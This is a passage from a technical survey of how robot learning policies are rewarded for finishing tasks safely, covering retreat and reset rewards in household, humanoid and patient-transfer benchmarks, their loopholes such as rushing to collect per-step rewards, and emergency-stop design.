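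The test episodes continue after success, so they also show whether the robot stayed within the conditions. The table gives results in apartments from the training set for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The picking and placing figures come from the tidying chore.

| Skill | Succeeded at some point | Successful at the end | Passed the force limit after succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 81.8% | 73.4% | 8.1% |
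| Place | 65.8% | 55.7% | 9.8% |
| Open drawer | 84.9% | 84.9% | 0% |
| Open fridge | 83.4% | 82.2% | 1.2% |
| Close drawer | 88.8% | 88.8% | 0% |
| Close fridge | 86.8% | 25.0% | 61.8% |

The fridge result is the clearest evidence in these benchmarks that a robot can reach a resting posture without staying safely in it. In most episodes, the robot closed the door, brought its arm back, came nearly to a standstill and then exceeded the collision limit. Opening the fridge had a similar problem in apartments the robot had not trained in, where 88.1% of episodes were successful at some point but only 37.3% were successful at the end. One possible cause is continued contact. The force total never goes down, so an arm that kept pressing on something with 100 newtons would reach the limit in 100 steps. The total also cannot distinguish a long, light push from a short, hard blow, so these figures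 do not show how dangerous the contact was.

The selection process did not discourage this behaviour. The researchers kept the version of each policy that most often succeeded at some point in an episode. In full chores, the next skill takes over at the first moment of success, but no skill takes over after the last one.

Choosing training examples by what happened after success may help. Shukla and colleagues also trained policies to imitate recorded episodes, using only recordings that stayed within the force limit. In the tidying chore, these policies went over the limit after about 2% of successful picks, compared with about 10% for policies trained by reinforcement learning. But the imitating policies succeeded less often overall, and they did little better than those trained by reinforcement learning with the fridge door, where 57% of all episodes went over the limit after success.

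The success condition also ignores how the object arrives. In about a quarter of placing episodes in the tidying chore, the robot let go more than 15 centimetres from the goal and the object fell into the permitted area. Under the 2022 rules, such a drop would have ended the episode as a failure. Rewarding the robot more for returning sooner gives it some incentive to drop things, as in the hasty placement in the cup example, but it is unclear whether that caused the drops here because there is no version trained without the return requirement to compare against.

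The benchmark was still difficult at the end of 2024. Even after the researchers removed all collision limits and accepted an object anywhere on the correct piece of furniture, no method completed more than 20% of any full chore. Success at picking and placing fell by 5 to 20%, depending on the skill, under a much lower force limit of 1,400 newtons, which the researchers took from industrial safety standards.

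### A learned pick against a planned one

A planner can also return an arm to rest without reinforcement learning. Szot and colleagues compared their learned picking skill with a *sense-plan-act* pipeline, which builds a three-dimensional map from depth cameras, searches for a collision-free path and then follows it. After grasping the object, the pipeline plans a second path back to the stored resting posture. They also tested a version of the pipeline with perfect knowledge of the scene and perfect control of the arm. Each figure is the success rate over 600 episodes.

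| Test condition | Learned | Planned | Planned, perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen settings | 91.7% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| New apartment layouts | 86.3% | 72.7% | 80.0% |
| New objects | 74.7% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| New receptacles | 52.7% | 60.3% | 60.7% |

The learned policy was far better than the planner in settings like those it had trained in, but it lost 39 percentage points when it had to pick from unfamiliar furniture: a shelf, an armchair and a TV stand. The planner lost only 10 and did better there. The researchers note that the shelf and the armchair are tight spaces and may be harder for any method.

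These figures compare whole skills, including finding, reaching and grasping the object and then returning. They do not show whether the learned policy hit the shelf on the way in or on the way out, so they are not enough to tell whether a learned return is better than a planned one.

In a separate analysis, Szot and colleagues divided the planner's failures on full chores into failures to find a valid arm posture at the target, to find a path to it, and to carry out the plan. They counted returns to rest together with picks and placements. Once the planner had a valid posture, it always found a path, and with perfect information it always carried out the plan. All its failures with perfect information came from the search for a posture, which a return to rest does not need because the resting posture is already stored. The planned return was therefore probably reliable, at least when the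 robot knew where the obstacles were. With ordinary cameras, the arm could still hit something the robot had not seen.

None of these benchmarks tests the rest term by training the same skill with and without it. Szot and colleagues varied the sensors, the camera positions, the time delay and the type of arm control. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* varied the starting positions and the navigation reward, while Shukla and colleagues varied the learning algorithm, the training examples and the number of objects each policy had to handle. The results show that robots can learn to place an object and return to rest under a combined reward and success condition, but not how much of that behaviour comes from the reward for returning or how many failed placements that reward causes.

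## A simulated humanoid trained to release an object and step back

In work they have since revised, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*LHM-Humanoid*, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid to carry objects around cluttered rooms, with and without an end-state reward. The household benchmarks lack this comparison. The reward encourages the humanoid to let go of an object once it is in place and move away from it. With the reward, the humanoid placed two objects in a row in 72.4% of episodes, compared with 56.2% without it. But when the reward was present from the start of training, the humanoid hardly learned to place anything.

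### Two objects without a reset

In each episode, the humanoid walks to a misplaced object, such as a laptop on a bed or a bin in a walkway. It lifts the object, carries it round the furniture and puts it down at its goal, then does the same with a second object. The humanoid starts the second task in whatever pose it ended the first, so it may be crouching or leaning, with its feet unevenly spaced and its back to the next object. Most earlier work of this kind resets the simulated body between tasks.

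The training set has 350 layouts of bedrooms, living rooms, kitchens and warehouses, with roughly four to ten obstacles in each. Another 66 tasks, with different layouts and objects, test how well the behaviour generalises. A placement succeeds if the object is within 20 centimetres of its goal, whatever the humanoid's pose. The retreat can therefore raise the success rate only through its effect on the objects. This makes the comparison easier to interpret than in the household benchmarks, where a robot had to return to rest to succeed.

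Zhang and colleagues argue that each task has to end in a *recoverable* state. The humanoid must be far enough from the object not to knock it with its next movement, and balanced well enough to carry on. This is a weaker requirement than a safe configuration, because the humanoid must be able to start its next task but need not be safe to leave standing there.

### Two teachers and a student

Training has three parts. The first produces a policy called Teacher 1, which starts by practising on single objects. It receives a task reward for approaching, grasping, carrying and placing the object, plus a style reward for moving like a human. The style reward comes from a second network trained to distinguish recorded human movement from the humanoid's. Once Teacher 1 can carry objects, the researchers continue its training with the release-and-retreat reward.

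Teacher 2 learns to continue from whatever state Teacher 1 leaves the humanoid in. Each of its training episodes runs Teacher 1 to the end, then gives Teacher 2 control. Teacher 2 has to regain a stable walk, turn towards the next object and deliver it. Its reward is the same as in the single-object practice, but without the retreat term.

Finally, the researchers combine both teachers into a single network, the *student*, using a method called DAgger. The student controls the humanoid, and for each state it reaches, one of the teachers supplies the action it should have taken. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, which don't appear in the teachers' runs. A student trained with DAgger placed both objects in 71.1% of episodes, close to the teachers' 72.4%, compared with 32.7% for a student that only copied the teachers' runs.

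### The reward, line by line

The release-and-retreat reward takes fourteen lines of pseudocode. It uses the distances from the humanoid's body to the object, from its hands to the object, and from the object to its goal.

- Line 1 selects the hand nearer to the object, so the humanoid gains little by letting go with one hand and holding on with the other.
- Lines 2 and 3 turn the body distance and the hand distance into scores, using 1 − exp(−αd) for a distance d. The score is 0 at zero distance, rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The constant α sets how quickly.
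- Lines 4 to 9 cap the distances. Beyond a set distance for the body, and another for the hand, the score is simply 1.
- Lines 10 to 13 are the gate, which the researchers call a mask. If the object is not within a small radius of its goal, both scores become 0.
- Line 14 takes a weighted average of the two scores.

In an invented example, α is 2 per metre, the caps are 1 metre for the body and 0.5 metres for the hand, and the two scores have equal weight. A humanoid that has just put a box down, with its body 0.5 metres away and its nearer hand 0.1 metres away, receives about 0.41 per step. If it steps back until those distances are 0.8 and 0.4 metres, it receives 0.67. It receives 1 anywhere beyond both caps, so it gains nothing by continuing to walk away, which could take it further from its next object.

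The humanoid starts each episode far from the box, so without the gate it could earn the reward for stepping back by staying where it is, like the cup arm that never left home. If the humanoid kicks the box off its goal while backing away, the reward drops to zero until the box is back. This discourages the humanoid from disturbing the box, even though the formula contains no penalty for touching it.

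This is a gated per-step reward. Unlike the household arms' progress reward, it gives the humanoid a reason to stay clear until the next task starts, as Zhang and colleagues intended. It also creates an incentive to hurry, as in the cup example.

### With and without the reward

The table compares the two teachers with a version in which Teacher 1 never received the retreat reward. Zhang and colleagues gave both versions the same observations, actions and amount of computing.

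| Measure | Training tasks, with | Training tasks, without | Unseen tasks, with | Unseen tasks, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First object placed | 88.8% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 69.2% |
| Second object placed | 72.9% | 60.5% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Both placed | 72.4% | 56.2% | 63.2% | 48.6% |
| First object's mean distance from goal | 0.25 m | 0.52 m | 0.35 m | 0.62 m |
| Second object's mean distance from goal | 0.48 m | 0.59 m | 0.50 m | 0.60 m |

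The results are averages over three training runs, and the figure for both objects typically varied by about 3.2 percentage points. The gains of 16.2 points on training tasks and 14.6 on unseen ones are much larger than that. As its design suggests, the reward also reduced how often the humanoid later displaced the first object, from 26.0% of episodes to 8.2%.

Some displaced objects must have counted as successes. Without the reward, first-object success was 81.1%, but the displacement figure means it could not have been above 74% if every displaced object had counted as a failure. Those objects must have stayed within 20 centimetres of the goal or counted as successes before they moved. Even a small displacement could matter if the object were a cup of coffee.

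Zhang and colleagues also report that, after a successful first placement, the humanoid placed the second object in 81.5% of episodes with the reward and 69.3% without it. These percentages are the success rate for both objects divided by the rate for the first, so they are not separate evidence, but they help show where the gain came from. If the reward had improved only the second stage, success on both objects would have risen from 56.2% to about 66%. The better second stage therefore accounts for roughly 10 points of the 16-point gain, and more frequent first placements account for the other 6.

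On unseen tasks, by contrast, the same calculation gives 77.5% and 70.2% for the second stage, a difference that explains only about 5 of the 14.6 points. Most of the gain came from the first object, before the second task had begun, so a better starting pose for the second task cannot explain it. A more likely reason is the gate, which makes the reward for every later step depend on the object being at its goal and staying there. In effect, the gate increases the reward for a good placement as well as for stepping back.

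The retreat reward was not the most important part of the training. Without the style reward, success on both objects fell to 10.4%.

The teachers and the student receive exact positions from the simulator, so their inputs always show whether the object has reached its goal. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the student that has only a first-person camera view and a written instruction. It placed both objects in 63.7% of episodes, compared with 48.7% for a version that learned from teachers trained without the retreat reward. The retreat reward therefore helped even when the final policy did not receive exact positions, although the teachers had them during training.

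### Five objects in a row

The researchers then tested the policies on sequences of up to five objects, without further training. The table gives results for the student, the version without the retreat reward, and Curriculum RL, a baseline that trains a single controller in stages.

| Object | Student | Without retreat reward | Single controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.8% | 82.1% | 90.4% |
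| Second | 76.1% | 60.0% | 51.8% |
| Third | 61.0% | 21.6% | 34.3% |
| Fourth | 38.5% | 4.1% | 22.3% |
| Fifth | 20.9% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| All five | 18.1% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The gap between the student and the version without the retreat reward is about 9 points at the first object and almost 40 at the third. This fits the idea that bad endings accumulate, since each one gives the next task a worse start and may leave another object in the way. Surprisingly, the version without the reward did worse than the single controller from the third object onwards. Training with two teachers helped with the second object, but that advantage did not last when neither teacher had learned to step back.

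Even the full system failed to complete more than four fifths of the five-object sequences. One possible reason is that only Teacher 1 received the retreat reward. The student had to apply what it learned from the first object to all the later ones, where Teacher 2's example did not specifically encourage retreating. But the sequences were also longer than any in training, so the results cannot separate these causes.

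### Adding the reward too early

When Zhang and colleagues trained the humanoid from scratch on both the task reward and the retreat reward, it placed the first object in only 10% of episodes. When they added the retreat reward after the humanoid had learned to carry objects, it placed the first object in 88.8%. Training on both from scratch gave the lower rate even though the gate keeps the retreat reward at zero until the object is in place, so that, they write, it "never competes with the task reward during transport".

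A retreat reward that starts at placement doesn't change the reward at any single step of the carry. But the humanoid learns from the return, which includes later rewards, so the retreat reward does change the value of the actions that lead up to placement. One network also has to learn both the carry and the retreat, so changes that help the humanoid let go after placement can alter how it holds the object beforehand.

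The gate also limits when the harm can have begun. If the objects start outside the gate's radius, the humanoid receives no retreat reward until it gets one near its goal, so until then the combined reward is identical to the task reward. The harm must have begun once the humanoid started, clumsily, to get objects to their goals. It was then still learning to keep its hands on the object, while the retreat reward favoured taking them off. It may have learned to let go too soon, or to shove the object into the radius and back away, but we cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

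Adding the reward later did not visibly harm the carrying. The humanoid placed the first object more often than the version without the reward, and its average distance from the goal was half as large. If the retreat reward made it hurry, the harm from hurrying was smaller than the reward's benefit.

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) tested this order of training more generally in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*. They divide a reward into a base part, for doing the task, and an auxiliary part, for how the robot does it, such as moving smoothly. Training starts with the base part alone and switches to the full reward once the learner's own value estimates for the policy are high enough. The method stores both rewards for every step, so the learner can reuse data from the first stage in the second.

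The researchers first tested the two-stage method on fifteen standard simulated control tasks, with an added penalty for large actions. Learners given the full reward from the start failed completely at some tasks, including one in which a finger has to spin an object, and learned only to keep their actions small. The two-stage method did as well or better on almost every task, and its advantage grew as the researchers increased the penalty's weight. They saw the same pattern with a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while keeping to a set speed, moving smoothly and staying near a planned path.

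On the control tasks tested, erasing the trained network at the switch reduced performance substantially, which suggests that the method's main benefit came from starting with a policy that could already do the task. With the mobile robot, phasing in the auxiliary rewards over 50,000 or 100,000 steps was no better than switching them on at once. A designer adding an end-state reward to a trained policy may therefore not need to phase it in, although none of these auxiliary rewards concerned what a robot does after success.

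A robot can earn a reward for small actions by standing still, without attempting the task, and the learners that failed did roughly that. The humanoid's retreat reward had a gate: it could not be earned until an object was at its goal. The humanoid's failure therefore probably had a different cause, although the same remedy worked in both cases. Because training failed despite the gate, a gate does not guarantee that an end-state reward is safe to use early in training.

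*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a later study of the two-stage method, adds robot tasks from ManiSkill3. It reports that the method helps most when the robot can learn the task but the auxiliary rewards conflict with the exploration it needs. Carrying objects fits that description, since the humanoid learned it well without the retreat reward. However, Freitag and colleagues cite work on autonomous trucks that used three stages and found them largely ineffective.

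A behaviour added late in training can also be hard to learn, because it may contradict what the robot already knows. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), two robots learn to carry an object together and set it down. Lowering the object conflicts with the lifting they learned earlier, and this stage became a bottleneck in the training run that the researchers analysed. Their method overcame it by automatically increasing the rewards for an earlier stage. A humanoid trained for a long time never to drop things might similarly be slow to learn to let go.

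### Letting go of a table

*TeamHOI* (Lionar and Lee, 2026) uses another end-state reward of this kind to train teams of two to eight simulated humanoids to carry a table to a target and put it down. When the table is within 3 centimetres of the target, each humanoid can earn a put-down reward. Letting go counts for 80% of it, and a humanoid gets that part in full once both hands are more than 7 centimetres from the table. Before then, the reward rises as the hands approach a height of 65 centimetres, which guides the humanoids to lower the table before letting go. The other 20% is for standing still. A humanoid still moving at half a metre per second gets about 37% of that part.

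Lionar and Lee also added this reward late. They left it off for the first day and a half of training, while the humanoids learned to approach and lift the table, then switched it on together with the transport rewards. They did this to save computing time and did not test using the reward from the start.

An end-state reward also has to be worth more than the rewards the robot gives up by finishing. In the paper's formula for the total reward, a humanoid can earn up to 2.8 at every step for touching the table, lifting it, transporting it and facing the right way, all of which require hands on the table. The put-down reward is at most 1. Unless the training code grants the other rewards in full once the table has arrived, a humanoid would earn more by holding the table at the target indefinitely.

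The teams succeeded in 97.5% to 99.5% of episodes with tables of normal weight. An episode counts as a success when the table comes within 3 centimetres of the target, before the humanoids have let go. For successful episodes, Lionar and Lee record the final distance as 3 centimetres regardless of what happens next, partly because the models they compared against moved erratically after putting the table down. They did not train a version without the put-down reward, so its effect is unknown.

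### Distance from the object as a substitute for safety

The retreat reward in *LHM-Humanoid* measures only the humanoid's distance from the object it has just placed, which is a small part of being safe. A humanoid that steps back into a bookcase gets the same reward as one that steps into open space. The rooms contain no people or moving obstacles, so the tests could not show whether it would back into someone. The reward also has no term for speed, posture or balance, so a humanoid lying on the floor a metre from the box could receive as much as one standing there. The rest of the training has to keep it upright. The put-down reward in *TeamHOI* does include stillness, but its conditions can be met with the hands 7 centimetres from the table.

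The reward also does not cover the last retreat. In a two-object episode, the humanoid finishes after placing the second object, and Teacher 2 received no reward for stepping away from it. That retreat matters most for safety because a person is most likely to approach once the humanoid has finished, but Zhang and colleagues designed retreats to prepare the humanoid for another task.

All the results come from simulation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that sensor noise, the limits of real motors and physical effects missing from the simulator could reduce performance on a real robot. They also did not compare the learned retreat with a scripted one. Their closest baseline switches between five separately learned skills, the last of which places and releases the object without stepping back. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning to retreat is better than not learning to,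 but a few hand-written steps backwards might have worked as well.

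## A patient-transfer robot and the loophole in its withdrawal reward

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to lift a medical mannequin out of bed, set it down in a wheelchair and let go. The mannequin represents a person, whereas the humanoids described so far handled boxes and tables. Part of the robot's reward is for returning to a default posture afterwards. The researchers explain two ways a learner can exploit rewards of this kind. They also replayed the learned movement on the physical robot.

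The robot, called AIREC, has 35 degrees of freedom, or independent movements: 14 in the arms, 12 in the hands, and 3 each in the head, the torso and a base that can move in any direction. It learned entirely in simulation, where the policy sends 30 commands a second. An episode lasts 10 seconds when the wheelchair is beside the bed and 15 when it is further away. The simulated person is 155 centimetres tall, has 15 joints and weighs between 11 and 33 kilograms. An episode ends early if the robot tips over, if the person falls or ends up too far away, or if the simulation breaks down. Success does not end the episode, so the robot keeps collecting reward after the transfer until time runs out.

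Much of the work goes into getting the robot to carry a person sensibly. Without extra guidance, learners threw the simulated person towards the wheelchair or carried them upside down by the ankles. The researchers therefore added a reward for keeping the robot's arms close to chosen points on the body, and another for moving the person along a roughly sketched path. The path reward counts only while the robot holds the person close. The remaining terms are rewards for precise placement and for returning to the default posture, two bonuses, and a penalty for losing balance.

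### How the robot earns the reset reward

The reset reward, as Miller and colleagues call it, starts from the posture error E, the average squared difference between the joints' current angles and their default angles. The robot's posture score is then

u = 1 − tanh(E/k)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, so that u is 1 in the default posture and close to 0 far away from it. The researchers chose k to give a score of 0.05 at the typical error just after placement. When every joint has covered half the distance home, the squared error is a quarter of what it was and the score is about 0.57.

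Only the torso, arms and head count towards the error. The researchers left out the base so that it could move freely while the robot disengages from the person, and the hands because their 12 joints would have dominated the average. A robot could therefore earn the full score with its fingers half closed and its base right beside the wheelchair, and the formula has no term for speed. The default posture is a better measure of a safe configuration than distance from the object, which *LHM-Humanoid* used, but it covers only part of one.

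At each step, the robot receives the posture score multiplied by a gate:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/w))

The program measures how far five points on the person's body (the shoulders, thighs and waist) are from their goals, and d is the largest of these distances. If the hips are in the seat but one shoulder hangs over the armrest, d is that shoulder's distance from its goal. The gate is close to 1 when d is well below the midpoint d₀ and close to 0 when d is well above it, and the width w sets how gradual the change is.

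The robot also receives two one-off bonuses, one when all five points have reached their goals and another when it has returned to its default posture with the person still in place. The policy's inputs include the posture error, the distances to the goals and the current value of the gate, which in simulation is enough information to determine whether the robot should be withdrawing.

The robot gives up the reward for keeping its arms close to the person when it withdraws. *TeamHOI* had a similar conflict between holding the table and letting go. The conflict is probably mild for the patient-transfer robot, since the guidance rewards make up only about 5 to 10% of the total return, and the robot did learn to withdraw.

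### Racing to the wheelchair

At first, the robot received a reward at every step for how precisely it placed the person. It rushed to the wheelchair to collect this reward for longer, and so placed the person less precisely. The incentive to hurry described in the cup example thus appeared in an actual training run.

The researchers replaced the reward with a progress reward based on the placement score, so holding a mediocre position for a long time earns nothing extra.

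However, the training used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At 30 steps a second, a reward that comes one second later is worth 26% less, so the robot still gains by making its progress sooner. The size of the remaining incentive can be worked out. If u_t is the placement score at step t, then in an episode long enough for its ending not to matter,

Σ γ^t (u_t − u_{t−1}) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t u_t − γu₀

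The left side is the discounted total of the progress rewards. The right side is the discounted total of the old per-step rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, or one hundredth, minus a constant that the policy cannot affect. With this discount factor, the new reward is therefore almost the old one at a hundredth of the size, so the main change is that it counts for less against the other rewards. Under the old reward, a quick, rough placement could earn up to a hundred times as much as it does now, relative to the bonus the robot forgoes by not having all five points in place.

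This calculation is not in the paper, which presents the progress reward as the fix but does not report how much precision improved. The calculation suggests that a designer who copies the fix should also check the size of the bonus for finishing properly.

Some policies also took a shortcut in simulation by pushing hard against the wheelchair to help lower the person. This worked because the simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, whereas a real one would have tipped over. The researchers enlarged the shape that the simulator uses to detect collisions with the chair, and the robot then kept clear of the real wheelchair.

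### Pushing the person aside

Just after placement, the robot's arms are still around the person. Without the gate, the reset reward would depend only on the robot's joints. An arm that dragged the person sideways while withdrawing would earn as much as one that slid out carefully, and might reset sooner. Miller and colleagues give this as their reason for the gate. They report that the racing happened, but say only that an agent can push the person.

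The gate has the same purpose as the one in *LHM-Humanoid*, and a robot that moves the person off the goal also loses some of its placement progress and cannot earn the second bonus. But this gate closes gradually instead of switching off at a set radius, which helps during training because a slightly better placement always earns slightly more.

A smooth gate also gives some reward when the placement is poor. The formula appears to use the same width as the placement score, about 14 centimetres for the simulated person. The paper does not give the midpoint. If it were 30 centimetres, as in the gate on the carrying reward, the gate would be 0.90 with the person exactly in place, 0.81 with the worst-placed point 10 centimetres off, and 0.50 with that point 30 centimetres off. Shoving somebody 10 centimetres across a wheelchair seat would then reduce the robot's reset reward by only about a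 tenth. The seat is 40 centimetres wide, so that could leave a person pressed against the armrest. How well the other rewards discourage such a shove depends on how closely the person must still be in place for the robot to earn the second bonus.

### Whether the hurry could return

The researchers turned the placement reward into a progress reward but left the reset reward as a per-step reward. The printed formula adds up σu over every step of the episode, so a robot that places the person and withdraws sooner collects the reset reward for longer. The same structure made the agent race before. It might do so again, but this is an inference from the formula, and Miller and colleagues do not report that it happened.

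Suppose a careful robot is back in its default posture two seconds before the end of a 10-second episode, with the gate fully open. It has 60 steps left to collect the full reset reward. If it did everything one second faster, it would have 90. If this were the only reward, and we ignore discounting and the small amounts the robot earns while returning to that posture, hurrying would increase its expected reward even if the chance of a successful transfer fell from 90% to just over 60%.

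The other rewards reduce this incentive. If the robot also lost one-off rewards worth 600 steps in the default posture when a transfer failed, hurrying by a second would increase its expected reward only if the success rate stayed above about 86%. The true threshold depends on the reward weights, which the paper does not list.

Several other features of the training limit the danger. The gate gives the robot a continuing reason to place the person well. The simulator caps each joint at half its maximum speed. A robot that loses its balance forfeits the rest of the episode and receives a large penalty. The researchers write that these balance measures discourage unstable postures "adopted only to accelerate task completion", so they evidently saw hurrying as a problem beyond the placement reward.

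One remedy would be to reward only the change in σu, which puts the gate inside the potential, as in the cup example. With a discount factor of 0.99, this would be much the same as cutting the existing reward's weight to a hundredth, as the calculation for the placement reward shows. The withdrawal reward might then be too small to outweigh the reward for staying close to the person, so the designer would have to adjust both.

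The experiments do not show how much the reset reward contributes to the withdrawal. Miller and colleagues tested their three guidance methods by adding them one at a time, in a task where the robot lifts a large ball into a box. They did not train a version without the reset reward, without its gate or without the second bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus or the per-step reward contributes more to the withdrawal.

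### Replaying the transfer on the real robot

For the hardware trial, the researchers recorded movements from the trained policy in simulation and replayed them on AIREC in a replica bedroom. The replay was *open-loop*, meaning that the robot did not adjust the movements to what its sensors detected. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall, weighed 15 kilograms, and wore jeans and a jumper. The researchers had loosely wrapped its wrists and its knees together to make it easier to handle.

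The robot lifted the mannequin from the bed, turned, lowered it into the wheelchair, released it and withdrew, all without help during the run. It succeeded with the wheelchair in two different positions. But the same recording did not always give the same result, and some runs failed. The researchers don't report how many runs succeeded or failed, so the trial shows that the whole sequence is physically possible but not how reliable it is.

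They replayed the commands at 10 a second, a third of the speed used in training, because the real robot's motor controller behaved differently from the simulated one and the difference grew with speed. A 10-second simulated transfer therefore took about 30 seconds. If the policy had learned to move too fast, the slower replay would have hidden much of the effect.

Open-loop replay also removes the gate's practical value. In simulation, the policy can respond if the person starts to slide as the arms withdraw, because its inputs change. The recorded motion continues the withdrawal whether or not the mannequin is properly seated. The simulation experiments suggest that a policy running live could do better. When trained with random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons on the person's chest, the robot learned to wrap one hand over the person's shoulder and hold them closer to its torso. The researchers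 did not test that response on the real robot.

### The robot's emergency stops

AIREC has built-in safety monitoring that can halt it during a transfer. One check protects its balance by tracking the *zero-moment point*, the point on the floor where the effects of the robot's weight and its own acceleration balance out. If this point leaves a square 12 centimetres on each side, the robot makes an emergency stop. By the paper's simplified formula, if the centre of mass is 80 centimetres directly above the middle of the square, a horizontal acceleration of only about 0.74 metres per second squared moves the point to the edge. That is less than a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity.

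In the simulation, crossing this limit ended the episode and brought a penalty of 1,000. The researchers also gave the policy the position of the zero-moment point as an input so that it could learn to stay within the limit. In the formula as printed, the reset reward is at most 1 per step, or 300 over a 10-second episode. Unless the unlisted weights are very uneven, the reward for withdrawing early could not offset the penalty for losing balance.

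The robot also stops when the commanded torque in a joint exceeds its rated limit, or when a joint is too far from its commanded position. These stops were frequent while the robot was lowering the mannequin, when the weight and the precision required brought several joints close to their limits. The researchers write that they could not overcome this directly. The training probably did little to prevent it. The simulator just caps an excessive torque at the motor's limit, and neither kind of stop is among the conditions that end a simulated episode, so the policy was apparently penalised for only one of the three kinds of stop.

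The wheelchair's low seat, 45 centimetres above the floor, made the problem worse because the robot had to trade a secure grip against its balance to reach it. The researchers suggest a higher seat, since some powered wheelchairs can rise to between 50 and 80 centimetres.

### Halting with a person in its arms

An emergency stop usually makes things safer when an arm has just put a cup on a shelf. But a transfer robot that stops halfway is still holding someone above the floor or over the edge of a wheelchair. Its motors, or its brakes if the arms have them, still bear the weight of a person who may be in pain, frightened or slowly slipping.

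Slipping is a real possibility. Miller and colleagues also had an expert try the lift by remote control, using a puppet-like device that copied the expert's movements to the robot. The mannequin kept slipping under its own weight faster than the expert could respond, and a frozen robot cannot respond at all. The paper does not specify whether AIREC's arms hold their position or give way after a stop, and either could be dangerous.

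Ordinary patient hoists have a separate function for this situation. The manual for an Invacare ceiling hoist describes an emergency stop that immediately halts all lifting and lowering, and an emergency lowering function for when the hoist has stopped working. To lower the patient, the carer keeps pulling a strap until the patient reaches a safe position. The 2021 final draft of ISO's *Assistive products — Hoists for the transfer of disabled persons* added a requirement for an emergency lowering device on mobile hoists and on those that raise a person to a standing position. A robot that supports a person with its arms needs a way to lower them at least as much as a hoist does, because a hoist normally carries the patient in a sling or seat that keeps supporting them when the motor stops.

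The same draft sets the minimum capacity of a mobile hoist at 100 kilograms, while AIREC can carry about 35. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre out would take 375 newton-metres at each shoulder, which is rated for 220. The present robot would exceed its limits by holding an adult, even before it began to lower them.

Standards for robots are less helpful. According to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, the current standard for robots that work alongside people doesn't cover robots that hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed. The report also describes a class of mobile robots that settle into a stable pose when someone switches them off, because their weight always stays over their base. But that description concerns only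 the robot, which can be stable even with a person hanging from its arms.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) points out that emergency stops on humanoids typically run one fixed manoeuvre without checking whether the robot can stop safely from its current state. Its alternative uses a learned stopping policy when that policy is predicted to succeed, and otherwise falls back on damping, in which the joints resist movement without holding a position. For a transfer robot, such a check would have to cover the person as well as the robot's balance, because arms that give way gently would still lower the person wherever they happened to be.

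The right response depends on how far the transfer has got. If the person is still lying on the bed, the robot can stop and wait for help. If they are in mid-air, it should probably lower them onto the bed or the wheelchair, whichever it can reach safely. If they are already half in the seat, finishing the movement may be better than stopping. The reset reward's gate stays almost closed until the person is in the wheelchair. That is correct for preventing an early withdrawal, but it leaves the robot with no training in how to abandon a transfer safely.

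## A second policy that learns to return to the starting state

One way to train a robot to abandon a task partway is to have a second policy return it to the starting state from wherever the first policy stops. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) proposed such a design in *Leave no Trace*, which researchers still use for comparison. A *forward policy* earns only the task reward, while a *reset policy* earns reward for reaching states like those in which episodes normally start. The two policies take turns, so the robot attempts the task, returns and tries again.

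The second policy was meant mainly to save labour. A robot that learns by trial and error on real hardware needs somebody to put things back after each attempt, and learning stops while it waits. Methods that reduce this work are called *reset-free learning*. They are also relevant to safety, because a robot that can always get back to its starting state has, by definition, done nothing irreversible.

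Separate policies also avoid the conflict between holding an object and letting go of it that arose with the carrying humanoid. The forward and reset policies can still share experience, because the learning algorithm can train each on steps the other took.

### Handing over before the damage

Q_reset(s, a) estimates the total reward the reset policy will collect if the robot takes action a in state s. Before the robot takes an action from the forward policy, the program compares this estimate with a threshold, Q_min. If the estimate is lower, the robot does not perform the action and the reset policy takes control. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an *early abort*. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, Q_reset estimates the probability that the robot will get back to the starting state.

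The threshold is harder to interpret when the policy receives rewards at every step. In the simulated robot tasks, rewards ranged from 0 to 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, so the maximum discounted total was about 100. If the reset policy earned 1 for each step in the starting state and 0 elsewhere, and was certain to get back in k steps, its expected total would be 100 × 0.99^k. That total falls below a threshold of 10 when k exceeds about 229, and below a threshold of 80 when k exceeds 22. The threshold therefore limits how far the robot strays as well as how much risk it takes. The actual rewards rose gradually as the robot or object neared its starting place, which makes the limit on distance less severe.

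Value estimates are unreliable in states the robot has never visited. The researchers therefore trained 20 estimates from different random starting weights, and in most experiments the robot aborted if any of them fell below the threshold. With a single estimate, the learner failed at a pushing task and still needed many manual resets.

Early aborts cannot prevent every accident, because the reset policy has to experience some irreversible states before it can predict them. If the reset policy fails to return to the starting state in N attempts in a row, the robot requests a manual reset.

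### Manual resets and task reward

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the design only in simulation. The table leaves out small penalties on effort.

| Task | Forward policy earns reward for | Reset policy earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | Ball in the cup | Ball hanging still below the cup |
| Pusher | Puck near its goal, arm near the puck | Puck near its starting place, arm near the puck |
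| Cheetah or walker on a cliff | Moving forward | Standing, near the starting point |
| Peg insertion | Peg near a point outside the hole | Peg in the hole |

The pusher can knock its puck out of reach, and the two running robots can fall off the edge. Neither accident ends the episode, so the robot stays stuck until someone resets it.

The pusher learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, which resets the scene after every episode, but it eventually earned the same task reward with half as many manual resets. The cheetah needed about a tenth as many and ended with a substantially higher reward. The researchers suggest that early aborts helped it learn because it wasted less time in states it could not recover from.

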